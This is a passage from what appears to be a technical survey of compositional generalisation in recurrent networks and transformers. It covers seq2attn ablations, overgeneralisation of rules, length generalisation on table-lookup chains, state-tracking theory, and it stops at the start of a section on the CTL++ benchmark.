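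McCoy and colleagues trained ten GRU sequence-to-sequence models, without attention, to reverse lists of up to six letters. They fitted the formula to the encoder's output, then gave the decoder the formula's vector instead. When the formula described each position by its distance from both ends of the list, the decoder still reversed at least 99.98% of the test lists correctly in every run. Counting positions only from the left worked much worse, and leaving positions out also worked poorly, so the quality of the fit depends on how the formula describes position.

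They also edited the vectors. For example, to change the third letter of "Q M Z" from Z to U, they subtracted the formula's term for "Z in third position" and added the one for "U in third position". The decoder then behaved as if it had read "Q M U". Such edits almost always worked in the GRUs, which means the decoder relied on the structure that the formula describes.

A network might still store "Z in third position" as a single unit, unrelated to Z in other positions. To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula again without any examples of certain letters in certain positions, such as C in third place, then checked whether it could predict the vectors for lists containing those pairs. If the network had no systematic way of combining letters and positions, the formula could only assign the leftover letters to the leftover places at random, which with three letters would be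 right one time in six. When several pairs were missing, the formula did well above chance in all but one of the combinations of network and list task they tried.

McCoy and colleagues withheld the letter-position pairs only from the formula, and the network had trained on them. The test therefore shows that the network's representations were systematic across combinations it knew, but not how the network would generalise to a letter in a position where it had never seen it.

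That gap is the basis of their explanation. A network may develop compositional representations only for the combinations it meets in training. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, a model that learns a separate vector for each word. After training, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" comes close to the one for "queen". Later researchers have questioned how well such sums work. But even if they work well, training would not have moved the vector for "queen" to the right place if the word had been missing from the training text. The vectors for the other words would still form the pattern.

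McCoy and colleagues suggest this as a possibility for future work to test. It applies less directly to a recurrent network, because word2vec has a separate entry for each word, while a GRU uses the same weights for every sequence. A GRU therefore always computes some hidden state for a new pair of tables, using weights trained on other pairs. Whether that state is the right one depends on how regular the learned function is outside the training data.

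Baan and colleagues' results suggest another way a network could have structure and still fail. Its encoder may represent the parts well while its decoder does not use them properly. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart in a lookup network by fitting the formula to the hidden states for trained pairs of tables, then using it to predict the states for pairs withheld from training. If the real states differed from the predictions, the problem would be in the representation, and if they matched but the answers were still wrong, it would be in the decoder.

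There is also a theoretical reason not to infer too much from structured representations. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) analyses kernel models, which make predictions for new inputs based on their similarity to the training examples. It finds that a neural network with random weights preserves compositional structure already in its input, so some structure can be present before any learning. Whether a model generalises also depends on how the structure of the task is reflected in the statistics of its training data.

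On the other hand, more precise measurements of structure may help predict behaviour. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how much a model's representation of an expression differs from what one could derive from its representations of the parts. In transformers trained on a variant of Lake and Baroni's commands, this error predicted accuracy on new combinations. The result is compatible with McCoy and colleagues' account if the error reflects how regularly the model combines parts in general, and not just how regularly it represents the combinations it was trained on.

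## Building the attention pattern into the architecture

Korrel and colleagues designed seq2attn to get the effect of attentive guidance without labelled attention patterns. The model trains only on inputs and answers, and its decoder receives so little information about the input that memorising whole combinations becomes difficult.

### Four limits on the decoder

Korrel's thesis reports that the ordinary lookup models collected all the relevant information in the encoder's final hidden state, which is also the decoder's starting state, and that they often attended only to that state. When this happens, the attention mechanism contributes little to how the model reaches its answer.

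Seq2attn puts a third recurrent network, the transcoder, between the encoder and the decoder. The transcoder starts from the encoder's final state and computes the attention weights. The decoder starts from a learned vector that is the same for every input, so it never receives a summary of the whole input. Without the transcoder, this decoder would have to compute its first attention weights from a state that contains no information about the input.

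The attention uses Gumbel-softmax, which Hupkes and colleagues had tested by itself, to select a single input position at each step. This prevents the decoder from receiving a blend of several symbols. If π_s is the usual softmax weight on position s, the model computes

ã_s = exp((log π_s + g_s)/τ) / Σ_i exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ)

where each g is a random number from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a constant called the temperature. The position with the largest ã_s gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. With this kind of noise, a position whose softmax weight is 0.7 wins 70% of the time, so the model tries out alternatives during training. Picking the largest value has no useful derivative, so gradient descent uses the derivative of ã instead. The best lookup model had a temperature of 5. This has no effect on which position wins, but it spreads the training signal more evenly over the positions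 that lost. In testing, the model drops the noise and takes the position with the highest weight.

Korrel and colleagues also changed what attention passes to the decoder. Ordinarily, the model uses an encoder hidden state to decide whether a position is relevant, and then passes that same state to the decoder as content. Seq2attn uses the hidden states only to decide relevance, and passes on the input embedding, which is the learned vector for the symbol itself. Unlike the hidden state at t1, the embedding of t1 is the same in every input, so the vector the decoder receives contains no information about a symbol's neighbours or position.

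The decoder still has a memory of its own. By the third step it has received 001, t2 and t1 one after another, and could in principle answer the combination as a whole. Korrel's thesis mentions that on some tasks the decoder did rely too much on vectors from earlier steps. The last change, called full focus, counters this by multiplying the decoder's previous hidden state, entry by entry, by the current context vector c_t:

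h_{t-1} = h̃_{t-1} ⊙ c_t

If an entry of c_t is near 0, the decoder loses the corresponding entry of its memory. The context vector acts rather like a gate, although its entries need not lie between 0 and 1. Full focus makes earlier symbols harder to use but does not remove them completely. The thesis calls full focus "arguably ad-hoc", offers no principled argument for it, and warns that it could bring back vanishing gradients, though this caused no trouble in the experiments.

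For the earlier example, in which t2 turns 001 into 010 and t1 turns 010 into 111, a model that solves the task works like this:

| Step | Symbol passed to the decoder | Decoder's previous output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | none | 001 |
| 2 | t2 | 001 | 010 |
| 3 | t1 | 010 | 111 |

The second and third rows contain exactly what a single lookup requires.

Korrel and colleagues trained ten models of each kind, after a separate search for the best settings. Every seq2attn model scored 100% on held-out inputs, held-out compositions and held-out tables, while the ordinary models averaged 38.25%, 43.28% and 7.86%. Seq2attn also learned to attend to the symbols from left to right, the pattern that attentive guidance had to supply. All of these tests used chains of two tables.

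### What each limit contributes

To separate the four changes, Korrel and colleagues added them to an ordinary model in every combination. The thesis lists the same scores with new compositions as a fourth test. This selection shows average accuracy in per cent:

| Changes to the ordinary model | Held-out inputs | Held-out compositions | Held-out tables | New compositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 38.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
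| One-position attention | 34.2 | 38.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Transcoder | 43.3 | 47.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Embeddings as values | 82.5 | 85.4 | 31.1 | 16.7 |
| Full focus | 85.8 | 91.7 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Embeddings and transcoder | 100 | 100 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| All except transcoder | 74.2 | 72.4 | 37.3 | 11.5 |
| All except embeddings | 90.8 | 91.1 | 28.3 | 2.1 |
| All except full focus | 97.5 | 98.4 | 24.3 | 0.0 |
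| All except one-position attention | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| All four | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All these models used the settings that suited the full seq2attn model, which may have put the partial versions at a disadvantage. The shared settings also explain why the unchanged model does slightly worse on held-out inputs here than in the main comparison.

Giving the decoder embeddings instead of hidden states more than doubles accuracy on held-out inputs and held-out compositions. Much of the ordinary model's failure therefore seems to come from the extra context in the hidden states. Full focus alone helps about as much. Restricting attention to one position has almost no effect by itself.

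Embeddings and a transcoder together are enough for pairs in which both tables appeared in other chains. Pairs with t7 or t8, which the models saw only as atomic tasks, also require full focus. A plausible reason is that a decoder that remembers earlier steps can learn to use t7 only in the position it has in atomic tasks. One version of the model in the thesis makes this kind of mistake on a new composition, ending its answer immediately after applying t7.

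Korrel and colleagues conclude that no subset of the changes matches the full model. This is true of the averages, but the version without one-position attention scored 100% in some runs. It averaged 66.67% on every test with a standard deviation of 47.14 points, which is possible only if two thirds of the runs scored 100% and the rest scored zero. The figures in the table fit three runs per version, so probably two runs were perfect and one failed completely. The other three changes can therefore produce a perfect solution without one-position attention. One-position attention may make training more reliable, but one failed run is very little evidence for that.

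A similar model from another group supports the idea that the content passed to the decoder should not depend on context. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, used an LSTM to decide which input word to attend to, but took the content from a vector that depended on that word alone. They tested the model on Lake and Baroni's navigation commands, with "jump" appearing in training only by itself. Over 25 runs, the median accuracy was 91.0%, but a few runs failed badly and lowered the mean to 78.4%. When Russin and colleagues let the content vectors carry information about the rest of the command, the mean fell to 42.3%.

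When Russin and colleagues let the decoder use the context-dependent vectors directly, alongside the word-only ones, accuracy was still 88.7%. They suggest that the model made little use of the context-dependent vectors because the word-only ones made translation easier. The two kinds of vectors may therefore not need to be strictly separated, as long as the decoder can use the word-only ones.

### Exceptions to the rule

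A high score on items withheld from training shows that a model can apply a rule to new items. Korrel and colleagues also tested models on items whose answers in the training data break the rule, to see how strongly the models tend to follow it.

The researchers changed the final string for three of the eight inputs of the composed task t1 t2 to a random one. They trained the model on all eight items, including the three exceptions, which it could learn only by memorising them. During training, they compared its outputs with the original, rule-based answers. A model that only memorises its training data should match five of the eight, apart from lucky guesses. A higher score means that the model is applying the rule to the exceptions, even though it has only been given the random answers for them. This is called overgeneralisation, after the stage at which children say "goed" although they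 hear "went".

Seq2attn models gave as many as eight out of eight rule-based answers between the fifth and fifteenth passes through the training data, then fell back to five as they memorised the exceptions. The ordinary model also memorised the exceptions but did not show as strong a tendency to apply the rule first. Eight out of eight is unlikely to be due to chance, since a model that guessed the last string of each exception would get all three rule-based answers only once in 512 tries.

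Unlike accuracy alone, the test shows that models learn the rule before the exceptions. It can also distinguish models that score equally well on withheld items. On the navigation commands, Korrel and colleagues found a condition in which both models were about equally accurate but seq2attn overgeneralised more. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) later applied a similar test to quantum-circuit models and neural networks, which showed different trends.

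Standard architectures also overgeneralise. *Compositionality decomposed* used a larger task, in which models carry out string operations such as reversing a list or repeating its last item. Four pairs of operations were given a new meaning when the two operations occurred together. In one setting, these exceptions made up 0.1% of the occurrences of the pair's less common operation. At the peak, ordinary LSTMs applied the old rule to 68% of the exceptions and Transformers to 88%.

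The result depended heavily on how rare the exceptions were. At 0.5% there was hardly any overgeneralisation, and at 0.01% the LSTM models were still giving rule-based answers when training ended. In the lookup test, the three exceptions make up roughly one in twenty of the training items that use t2, so seq2attn's tendency to apply the rule looks strong, although the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. After the LSTM models stopped applying the rule, they often produced neither the rule-based answer nor the correct exception.

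Networks can learn a rule before its exceptions even when the task requires no composition. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked people to sort eight pictures of bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six pictures and the wrong answer for the other two. People who saw the pictures in mixed order were right on only 44% of the exceptions in the first block of trials, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests they were applying the rule. Small feedforward networks, trained by gradient descent on the same sequences of trials, went through a similar mix of strategies. Rubruck and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules that explain most of the data.

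The order is not always so clear. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained plain networks to predict a smooth curve with one section shifted upwards. The networks began to learn the shifted section early, drifted back towards the unshifted curve, and then recovered. The drift was large when the shifted section made up 2.5% of the training points and almost disappeared at 40%. For one of the four curves Sabatelli tried, the drift was practically absent from the start. A model can therefore learn a rule without visibly overgeneralising it.

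The lookup test is therefore useful mainly for comparing two models given the same exceptions. Overgeneralisation in a single model could result from the rarity of the exceptions or a general preference for simple patterns. The test also does not show that a model reads t1 and t2 as separate symbols, because even if the model treated the whole code as a single name, five unaltered examples would be enough to identify the two steps behind it. Seq2attn's perfect score on held-out compositions is better evidence that it reads the symbols separately.

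More overgeneralisation is not necessarily better, either. *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language*, a 2021 case study of machine translation, followed 20 English idioms during training and found that models translated them literally before memorising the right translation. They might translate "by heart" using the Dutch word for the organ. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) found that trained transformers typically still translate idioms too literally, and recommended checking that techniques which favour composition do not make this worse.

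### Ordinary parts in a designed arrangement

Seq2attn combines familiar components (GRUs, embeddings and attention) and is trained by gradient descent on the usual loss. It is given no attention targets during training and has no separate module for each table. Russin and colleagues describe their own model as standard recurrent networks with one added constraint, which nearly describes seq2attn too. On this view, recurrent networks can learn to compose reliably from examples, and the ordinary sequence-to-sequence model fails because it gives the decoder too many other ways to fit the data.

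But the constraint provides much of the solution. The transcoder chooses which symbol the decoder works on next, much as a controller chooses a module, so seq2attn is not a standard recurrent network as defined here. In the thesis, Korrel assumes that the restricted flow of information requires a compositional solution "by design". Duneau distinguishes models built from parts that match the structure of the task from models that only behave as if they were. Seq2attn is between the two, because its architecture separates the symbols but it has to learn what they mean and when to use them.

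*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a reason why such a design should work. It argues that a network is certain to generalise to new combinations if and only if its structure matches the task's and its internal representations hold no more information than they need. Korrel and colleagues built in much of this by hand, whereas an ordinary network would have to acquire both properties through training.

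The design also had to change from task to task. Full focus hurt performance on symbol rewriting, so Korrel left it out for that task. In a preliminary experiment on English-to-German translation, attending to one word at a time was too restrictive, so Korrel replaced it with a method that can spread attention over several words. With that change, seq2attn translated about as well as an ordinary model.

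Even the lookup task suits seq2attn only in the format Hupkes and colleagues used, with one output symbol for each input symbol. If the model had to output only the final string for "001 t2 t1", the transcoder could pass on just one input symbol before the decoder produced its output. Because the decoder always starts from the same vector, that output would depend only on the symbol it received. Training could not teach the model to compose the two tables in this format, whereas Liška and colleagues' plain LSTMs did about as well in it as when they also output the intermediate result.

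## Longer chains and the order in which the task is read

Most of the scores so far come from chains of two tables. A network that has learned the general step of applying the next table to the current string should be able to repeat it on chains longer than any in its training data. Researchers call this length generalisation, or sometimes productivity. Even the guided models of Hupkes and colleagues failed on longer chains unless the experimenter supplied the correct attention. Two later studies of recurrent networks on longer chains got nearly opposite results.

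### From four tables to nine

Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019), in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, trained models on chains of one to four tables and tested them on chains of five to nine. Six random tables give 12,432 possible items of up to four tables. They held out 3,000 of these to test the lengths used in training and trained on the rest, about three quarters.

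The format followed Hupkes and colleagues, with the string first and every intermediate result written out. The model also had to write an end symbol, whereas in the earlier work the program stopped the output after the right number of steps. All the models were small GRU encoder-decoders with 128 hidden units, and they differed only in their attention. The best ordinary version used the attention method of the transformer, with a code added for each symbol's position. It answered every withheld item of familiar length correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the chains were three tables longer.

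Dubois and colleagues trace this to the problem that probably affected the guided models too: ordinary attention needs a count in the hidden states to find the next symbol. Their location attention computes the position directly. It places a bell-shaped weighting over the input, with positions scaled to run from 0 to 1, and centres it at

μ_t = ρ₁ᾱ_{t−1} + ρ₂/(n − 1) + ρ₃

ᾱ_{t−1} is the average position of the previous step's attention, and n is the number of input symbols. The network computes the three weights at each step. ρ₁ and ρ₃ act as switches between 0 and 1, and ρ₂ stays close to a whole number. Setting ρ₁ and ρ₂ to 1 and ρ₃ to 0 moves the attention one symbol to the right. With these weights, the attention moves through positions 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 for the five symbols of "000 t1 t1 t2 .". The same setting works for an input of any length.

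Models with location attention did much better on longer chains, but they still often failed to give the complete answer. The strings they wrote were always correct, but they often wrote the end symbol too soon. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the decoder counts its output steps. No training answer contains more than five strings (the original and four results), so a model can learn to stop after five without making an error in training. The limit was not rigid, since the models often managed a couple of extra steps.

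Accuracy on complete answers thus depends on both applying the tables and stopping at the right point. Models with ordinary attention had trouble stopping, and their attention also became less accurate on longer chains. Averaged over three versions of the task, their attention error rose from 2.8 at familiar lengths to 13.9 with five added tables. In a model that could mix location and content attention, it rose from 2.1 to 6.7.

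One of the other versions reversed the input, so that "000 t1 t1 t2" became "t2 t1 t1 000". Attention then had to start at the string at the end and move backwards through the tables. The best ordinary model and the new ones still scored 100% on chains of familiar lengths. But even the model with mixed attention scored no more than 40% with one added table and 5% with two. Ignoring the early stops raised these scores only slightly.

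### A plain LSTM on chains of ten tables

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, tested an LSTM without a decoder or attention. It reads an input such as "101 d a b", in which d comes first and b last, and then selects one of the eight strings as its final answer. It outputs no intermediate results and does not have to predict when to stop.

The experiment used nine random tables and represented each string as one symbol. The networks trained on 53,704 items with up to five tables, at most about a tenth of the possible items of those lengths, and were tested on chains of nine or ten tables. A second version used the same problems in reverse order, with the string last, as in "b a d 101". The scores are averages over five training runs, and a random guess is right 0.125 of the time.

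| Network | Up to 5 tables, string first | Up to 5 tables, string last | 9–10 tables, string first | 9–10 tables, string last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

With the string first, the LSTM averaged a perfect score on chains about twice as long as any it had trained on, with no measurable variation between runs. In the search by Liška and colleagues, by contrast, fewer than one network in a hundred scored above 90% on a much easier test. Csordás and colleagues used chains of six to eight tables to choose which stage of each network's training to test, so their experiment included some selection for longer chains, though only among solutions that training had already found.

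When the string came last, the LSTM performed poorly even at lengths seen in training. A bidirectional LSTM combines a network that reads left to right with one that reads right to left. One of the two always reads the string first and then the tables in the order they are used, which explains the bidirectional LSTM's perfect scores in both versions.

Reading the task in both directions helps only if one direction matches the order of computation. Csordás and colleagues also tested nested arithmetic, such as ((4*7)+2) with results taken modulo 10, where the innermost operation can be anywhere in the expression. Both the LSTM and the bidirectional LSTM scored at least 0.98 at the depths seen in training, but on more deeply nested expressions the LSTM scored 0.74 and the bidirectional LSTM 0.82.

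### Why the order matters

Applying the tables g and c from the earlier example to 001 shows what a network has to remember in each case. In the string-last rows, the lists give the results for the eight possible strings, from 000 to 111.

| Version | Symbol read | What the hidden state must determine |
|---|---|---|
| String first | 001 | 001 |
| | g | 110 |
| | c | 111 |
| String last | c | 011, 000, 101, 110, 001, 010, 111, 100 |
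| | g | 101, 111, 000, 100, 011, 001, 110, 010 |
| | 001 | 111 |

When the string comes first, the hidden state only has to store the current 3-bit string, and the tenth lookup is the same operation as the second. A network that has learned this operation on short chains can repeat it on long ones, as long as the hidden states for different strings remain distinct.

When the string comes last, the network reads the table names before the string they apply to, so its hidden state must work for all eight possible strings. After "c g", the state must determine the combined function "g, then c". Suppose instead that two sequences of table names produced different functions but left the network in the same state. The functions would differ on at least one string. If that string came next, the network would give the same answer in both cases, and at least one of those answers would be wrong.

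There are 40,320 one-to-one functions on eight strings, and long chains of nine random tables will almost certainly produce all of them. The network therefore needs 40,320 distinct states, or about 15.3 bits. Each step is also harder to learn. When the network reads g after c, it has to rearrange the whole stored list, because the new entry for each string x is the old entry for g(x). If a network learned each combination of state and table name separately, it would have 8 × 9 = 72 transitions to learn with the string first and 40,320 × 9 = 362,880 with the string last, which is nearly seven times the number of training items. It could avoid most of this work by discovering a single rule for rearranging the eight entries.

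Fifteen bits is not much for an LSTM with 200 units, so lack of space is probably not the main obstacle. Csordás and colleagues also tested an LSTM with an external memory, which scored only 0.57 at familiar lengths and 0.18 on longer chains when the string came last. Storing the table names as a list would not solve the problem either. The list grows with every table, reaching about 32 bits for ten, and the network must answer as soon as the string arrives, with no further steps to go through the list.

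A decoder that writes intermediate results does have those further steps. At each one, it could look back at one table name and apply that table to its previous output. This may be why the encoder-decoders of Dubois and colleagues could handle reversed input at familiar lengths while the LSTM of Csordás and colleagues could not.

### The lookup task as state tracking

When the string comes first, the lookup task amounts to simulating an automaton with eight states, one for each string. Each table name moves the automaton from one state to another. This automaton is much simpler than the one Liška and colleagues designed by hand, which had to store the table names before reading the string.

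Following an automaton in this way is an example of state tracking, which means working out the state of something after a sequence of changes. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of reading a list of swaps among five balls and finding where ball 5 ends up. They treat each change as an element of a set whose members can be combined, and the task is to compute the product of the whole sequence. In the lookup task, the elements are functions on the eight strings, and combining them means applying one after another. When the string comes last, the task is to track this product, but when it comes first, the task is to track only what happens to that one string.

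Following a sequence of rearrangements of five objects has become a standard test of state tracking. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) says that a broad family of state-tracking problems can be converted into this one. Merrill and colleagues proved that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, transformers and common state-space models with a fixed number of layers cannot solve it for arbitrarily long sequences. The problem seems to require a number of successive steps that grows with the sequence, and these models' computation is too parallel to provide them. A simple recurrent network can solve it because it can simulate any finite automaton. Random lookup tables almost always generate a set of rearrangements that is hard in the same sense, so these results also apply to the lookup task with chains of unlimited length.

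Merrill and colleagues also trained networks to combine sequences of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, and gave them the correct running product after every symbol. A one-layer recurrent network learned the task at every length they tried, while transformers and the state-space models S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. They trained and tested each network on sequences of the same length, so the experiment did not test how well the networks generalise to longer ones.

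Csordás and colleagues found a similar dependence on depth. They built a modified transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly and can leave a symbol unchanged until it needs to be processed. With 14 repetitions, it was perfect on chains of nine and ten tables in both orders. With eight, it scored 0.23 on those chains when the string came first and 0.24 when it came last, but was still perfect on chains of up to five.

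Merrill and colleagues' results for S4 and Mamba show that recurrence alone does not enable a model to follow an arbitrary automaton. Both models carry a state from one symbol to the next, but their updates are too restricted. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) likewise argues that a model needs recurrence to track arbitrary changes of state, but that the most popular form of recurrence cannot do it. With a richer update, even a linear recurrent network can succeed. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote the rearrangement task as computer code that occasionally prints the current state. Linear recurrent networks capable of state tracking did well on it, while transformers failed. But when the networks could not fully observe every change, linear ones could do worse than non-linear ones.

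Recurrence has an especially clear effect when added to a transformer. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) compares an ordinary eight-layer transformer with a version in which four of the eight layers carry information from each symbol to the next. After training on sequences of up to 32 swaps of five objects, the recurrent version gave the correct final arrangement for 97.3% of sequences of 256 swaps. The ordinary transformer scored 0.85%, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. Removing the recurrent connection from the modified model reduced its accuracy to near chance at 64 swaps and beyond.

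In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how much data LSTMs and transformers need to learn state tracking at sequence lengths seen in training. One task was to add a sequence of numbers modulo 5. When the training sequences had two to ten numbers and the only training signal was the correct final sum, an LSTM needed 707 examples. A six-layer transformer did not learn the task reliably even with the largest available training set.

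They also measured whether a network uses the same method at different lengths. For this they compared the number of examples needed to train a separate network for each length, N_n, with the number needed to train one network on all lengths together, N_joint:

κ = (Σ_n N_n) / N_joint

A κ well above 1 means that what the network learns at one length helps it at others. LSTMs had such values both when they received only the final sum and when they received the running sum after each number. The transformers' values were around 1 or below. In the format that needed the fewest examples, κ was 0.28, so training on several lengths together was much less efficient than training a separate transformer for each length. Composing rearrangements of five objects gave the same pattern. Networks with high values also tended to work on longer sequences than they had trained on.

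### How a network learns an automaton from examples

Some recurrent networks learn to handle sequences longer than any in their training data, even though the training loss never rewards this. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied why. Their main task was streaming parity, in which the network reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. An automaton needs only two states for this, switching between them whenever it reads a 1.

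The researchers trained a simple recurrent network of 100 units on every sequence of up to ten binary digits. At regular intervals, they extracted an automaton from the network by treating each distinct hidden state as a state of the automaton. The automaton had few states before training. During training, it grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every sequence, about 2,000 in all, which meant the network had in effect memorised the training set. Just as the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged, every transition led back to an existing state, and the errors on all longer sequences disappeared at the same time. The network remained correct on sequences of up to 10,000 digits.

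Gradient descent can cause such mergers without any direct reward for simplicity. Suppose two sequences have nearby hidden states and need the same outputs from then on, but only one state currently gives the right output. Because nearby states give similar outputs, moving the wrong state towards the right one reduces the loss. Van Rossem and Saxe worked out when this process makes two states meet. The sequences must require the same output after every continuation in the training data, and, roughly,

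C < N · G^(n−m)

where N is the number of continuations in the data and G is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between states. It is below 1 when the starting weights are small. The exponent contains the length m of the shorter of the two sequences and the length n of the shortest continuation, which is zero in this task. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

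Mergers are therefore more likely with more data, smaller starting weights and longer sequences. With G = 0.5, the right-hand side is 128 times larger for sequences of ten digits than for sequences of three. In the experiments, all 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every possible continuation. Many other pairs that agreed did not merge, so the final automaton had more states than necessary. A standard reduction method showed that it was still equivalent to the two-state one.

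Van Rossem and Saxe then varied the amount of data and the scale of the initial weights. Every network learned its training set, but accuracy on sequences of 100 digits jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. Networks on one side kept the tree, and those on the other formed a finite automaton. The results were similar for tasks based on randomly generated automata and for networks with a different activation function. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, they found no clear merging in the hidden states, but the attention patterns showed something like it.

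The theory considers pairs of states one at a time and leaves out noise and other effects on the network as a whole. It also has an unknown constant, so it cannot predict how much data a particular network needs. But it describes in detail how ordinary training can turn a memorised list into a procedure.

In the string-first lookup task, the same process would merge "001 g" with "011 c", the equivalent beginnings from the earlier example. The number of continuations that can cause this merge depends strongly on the length of the training chains. With eight tables and chains of at most two, the only nine continuations are stopping there or applying one of the eight tables. With nine tables and chains of up to five, there are 7,381. Only some of these appear in the training data of Csordás and colleagues, but there should still be far more than nine. The longer chains also contain longer sequences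 that can merge.

### Comparing the failures with the success

The four lookup experiments differ in many ways at once. The last column shows results for networks trained without guidance or special attention.

| Study | Longest training chain | Different training items | Input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liška and colleagues | 2 tables | 448 | codes first, string as three characters | each result, bit by bit | average of 19.6% on held-out inputs |
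| Hupkes and colleagues | 2 tables | 232 | string first, as one symbol | copy of the string and each result | no configuration above 30% on held-out data |
| Dubois and colleagues | 4 tables | about 10,000 | string first, as one symbol | copy of the string, each result and an end symbol | 100% at familiar lengths, 0% with three added tables |
| Csordás and colleagues | 5 tables | 53,704 | string first, as one symbol | final result only | 100% on chains of 9–10 tables |

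Some of the differences can't explain the success by themselves. Hupkes and colleagues also put the string first and represented it as one symbol, and their unguided networks still failed. Liška and colleagues used no separate decoder, and their poor results did not change when they asked only for the final answer.

Reading order is probably not the whole explanation for Liška and colleagues' results either. Their network had to remember only the names of two tables, which takes 6 bits, and then had several output steps to apply them. The order may still have made learning harder. A bidirectional network would not have fixed this. Their codes list the tables in order of use and then the string, so reading «gc:001» from right to left gives the string first but the tables in the wrong order.

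In Hupkes and colleagues' experiments, unguided models generalised poorly even at familiar lengths. Dubois and colleagues trained the same general kind of network on far more items and on longer chains, and it got all the withheld items of familiar length right. They also used a different attention mechanism and heavy dropout. Dropout alone may not explain the improvement, though, because Korrel and colleagues included it in their search and their unguided model still scored only 38% on held-out inputs. The early networks may therefore have failed to compose mainly because they were trained on too few items and on chains that were too short, which would fit the merging theory.

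Failure on longer chains seems to be a separate problem, since the models of Dubois and colleagues composed well up to four tables and failed beyond that. The format in which they had to answer is a likely cause. Ebrahimi and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they gave the same LSTM several output formats. These are their results for addition modulo 5 with up to ten numbers per training sequence. The last column gives accuracy at twice the maximum training length for networks trained on the largest data set, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

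| What the LSTM writes | Training lengths | Examples needed | Score at twice the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum after each number | 2–10 | 107 | 1.00 |
| Final sum only | 2–10 | 707 | 0.93 |
| Final sum only | 10 | 5,900 | 0.01 |
| All running sums, after reading everything | 2–10 | 28,400 | 0.01 |

Writing all the partial results after reading the whole input made the task much harder to learn and prevented length generalisation. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to memory, because the network has to reconstruct the computation from the beginning. The encoder-decoders in the lookup experiments also answered only after reading everything, but they could use attention to look back at the input, so the result does not directly apply to them.

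The table also shows that training on sequences of different lengths helps. An LSTM trained only on sequences of ten numbers could learn the task at that length without learning a step it could repeat. Csordás and colleagues trained on every length from one to five, so their network had to give the right answer at several points along a chain.

No lookup experiment has separated chain length from the amount of training data. With few tables, a large data set requires longer chains, because nine tables give only 720 different items with chains of one or two. Matching the 53,704 items of Csordás and colleagues with pairs alone would take about 80 tables. No one has trained the encoder-decoder of Hupkes and colleagues on that larger data set with only the final answer required, or trained the plain LSTM on the 232 items Hupkes and colleagues used.

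The effect of using a single symbol for each string is also uncertain. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that recurrence improves length generalisation in state tracking only when operations and their positions are suitably represented. Its best results relied on atomic representations, and even then accuracy approached chance on much longer sequences. A lookup network that reads a string as three separate characters must first combine them, but it does this only once per chain, so the added difficulty may be small.

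Another untested possibility is that the scale of the starting weights matters. In their re-runs, Liška and colleagues compared two sets of starting weights drawn from the same range, so they could not tell whether a smaller range would have led more networks to compose.

The plain LSTM's perfect score on chains of ten tables does not show that it could use a table it had seen only as an atomic task, or combine tables that had never appeared together. All nine tables appeared in chains during training, and with so many items nearly every pair of neighbouring tables must have appeared too, so the network could have learned each table from the chains. The same group later tested combinations of tables that had never appeared together, using a benchmark called CTL++.

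## New combinations of known functions: the CTL++ tests

A network that has practised each step in shorter chains may succeed on longer ones. It may still be unable to apply table c to the output of table g if c never followed g in training.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) test new combinations of known functions in *CTL++*, named after "compositional table lookup", their term for the lookup task. They divide the tables, which they call functions, into groups and control which groups can follow one another in training. The test chains use the group sequences left out of training. Korrel and colleagues had withheld eight of the 36 pairs of tables, chosen at random, so most tables still followed several of the others. In CTL++, a function may never have followed any member of a particular group in training.

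### Three ways to split the functions

All three variants use 32 random one-to-one functions on eight symbols. The networks were trained on 300,000 examples with up to six functions each, and had to output only the final result. The starting symbol comes last in the input, so "c b a 3" means applying a to 3, then b, then c. The examples below list functions in the order they are applied.

Variant A, for "alternating", has two groups of functions. Neighbouring functions in a training chain always come from different groups, while all the functions in a test chain come from the same group. In variant R, for "repeating", training chains stay within one group and test chains alternate between the two. In both variants, the network is also trained on each function by itself, with all eight symbols.

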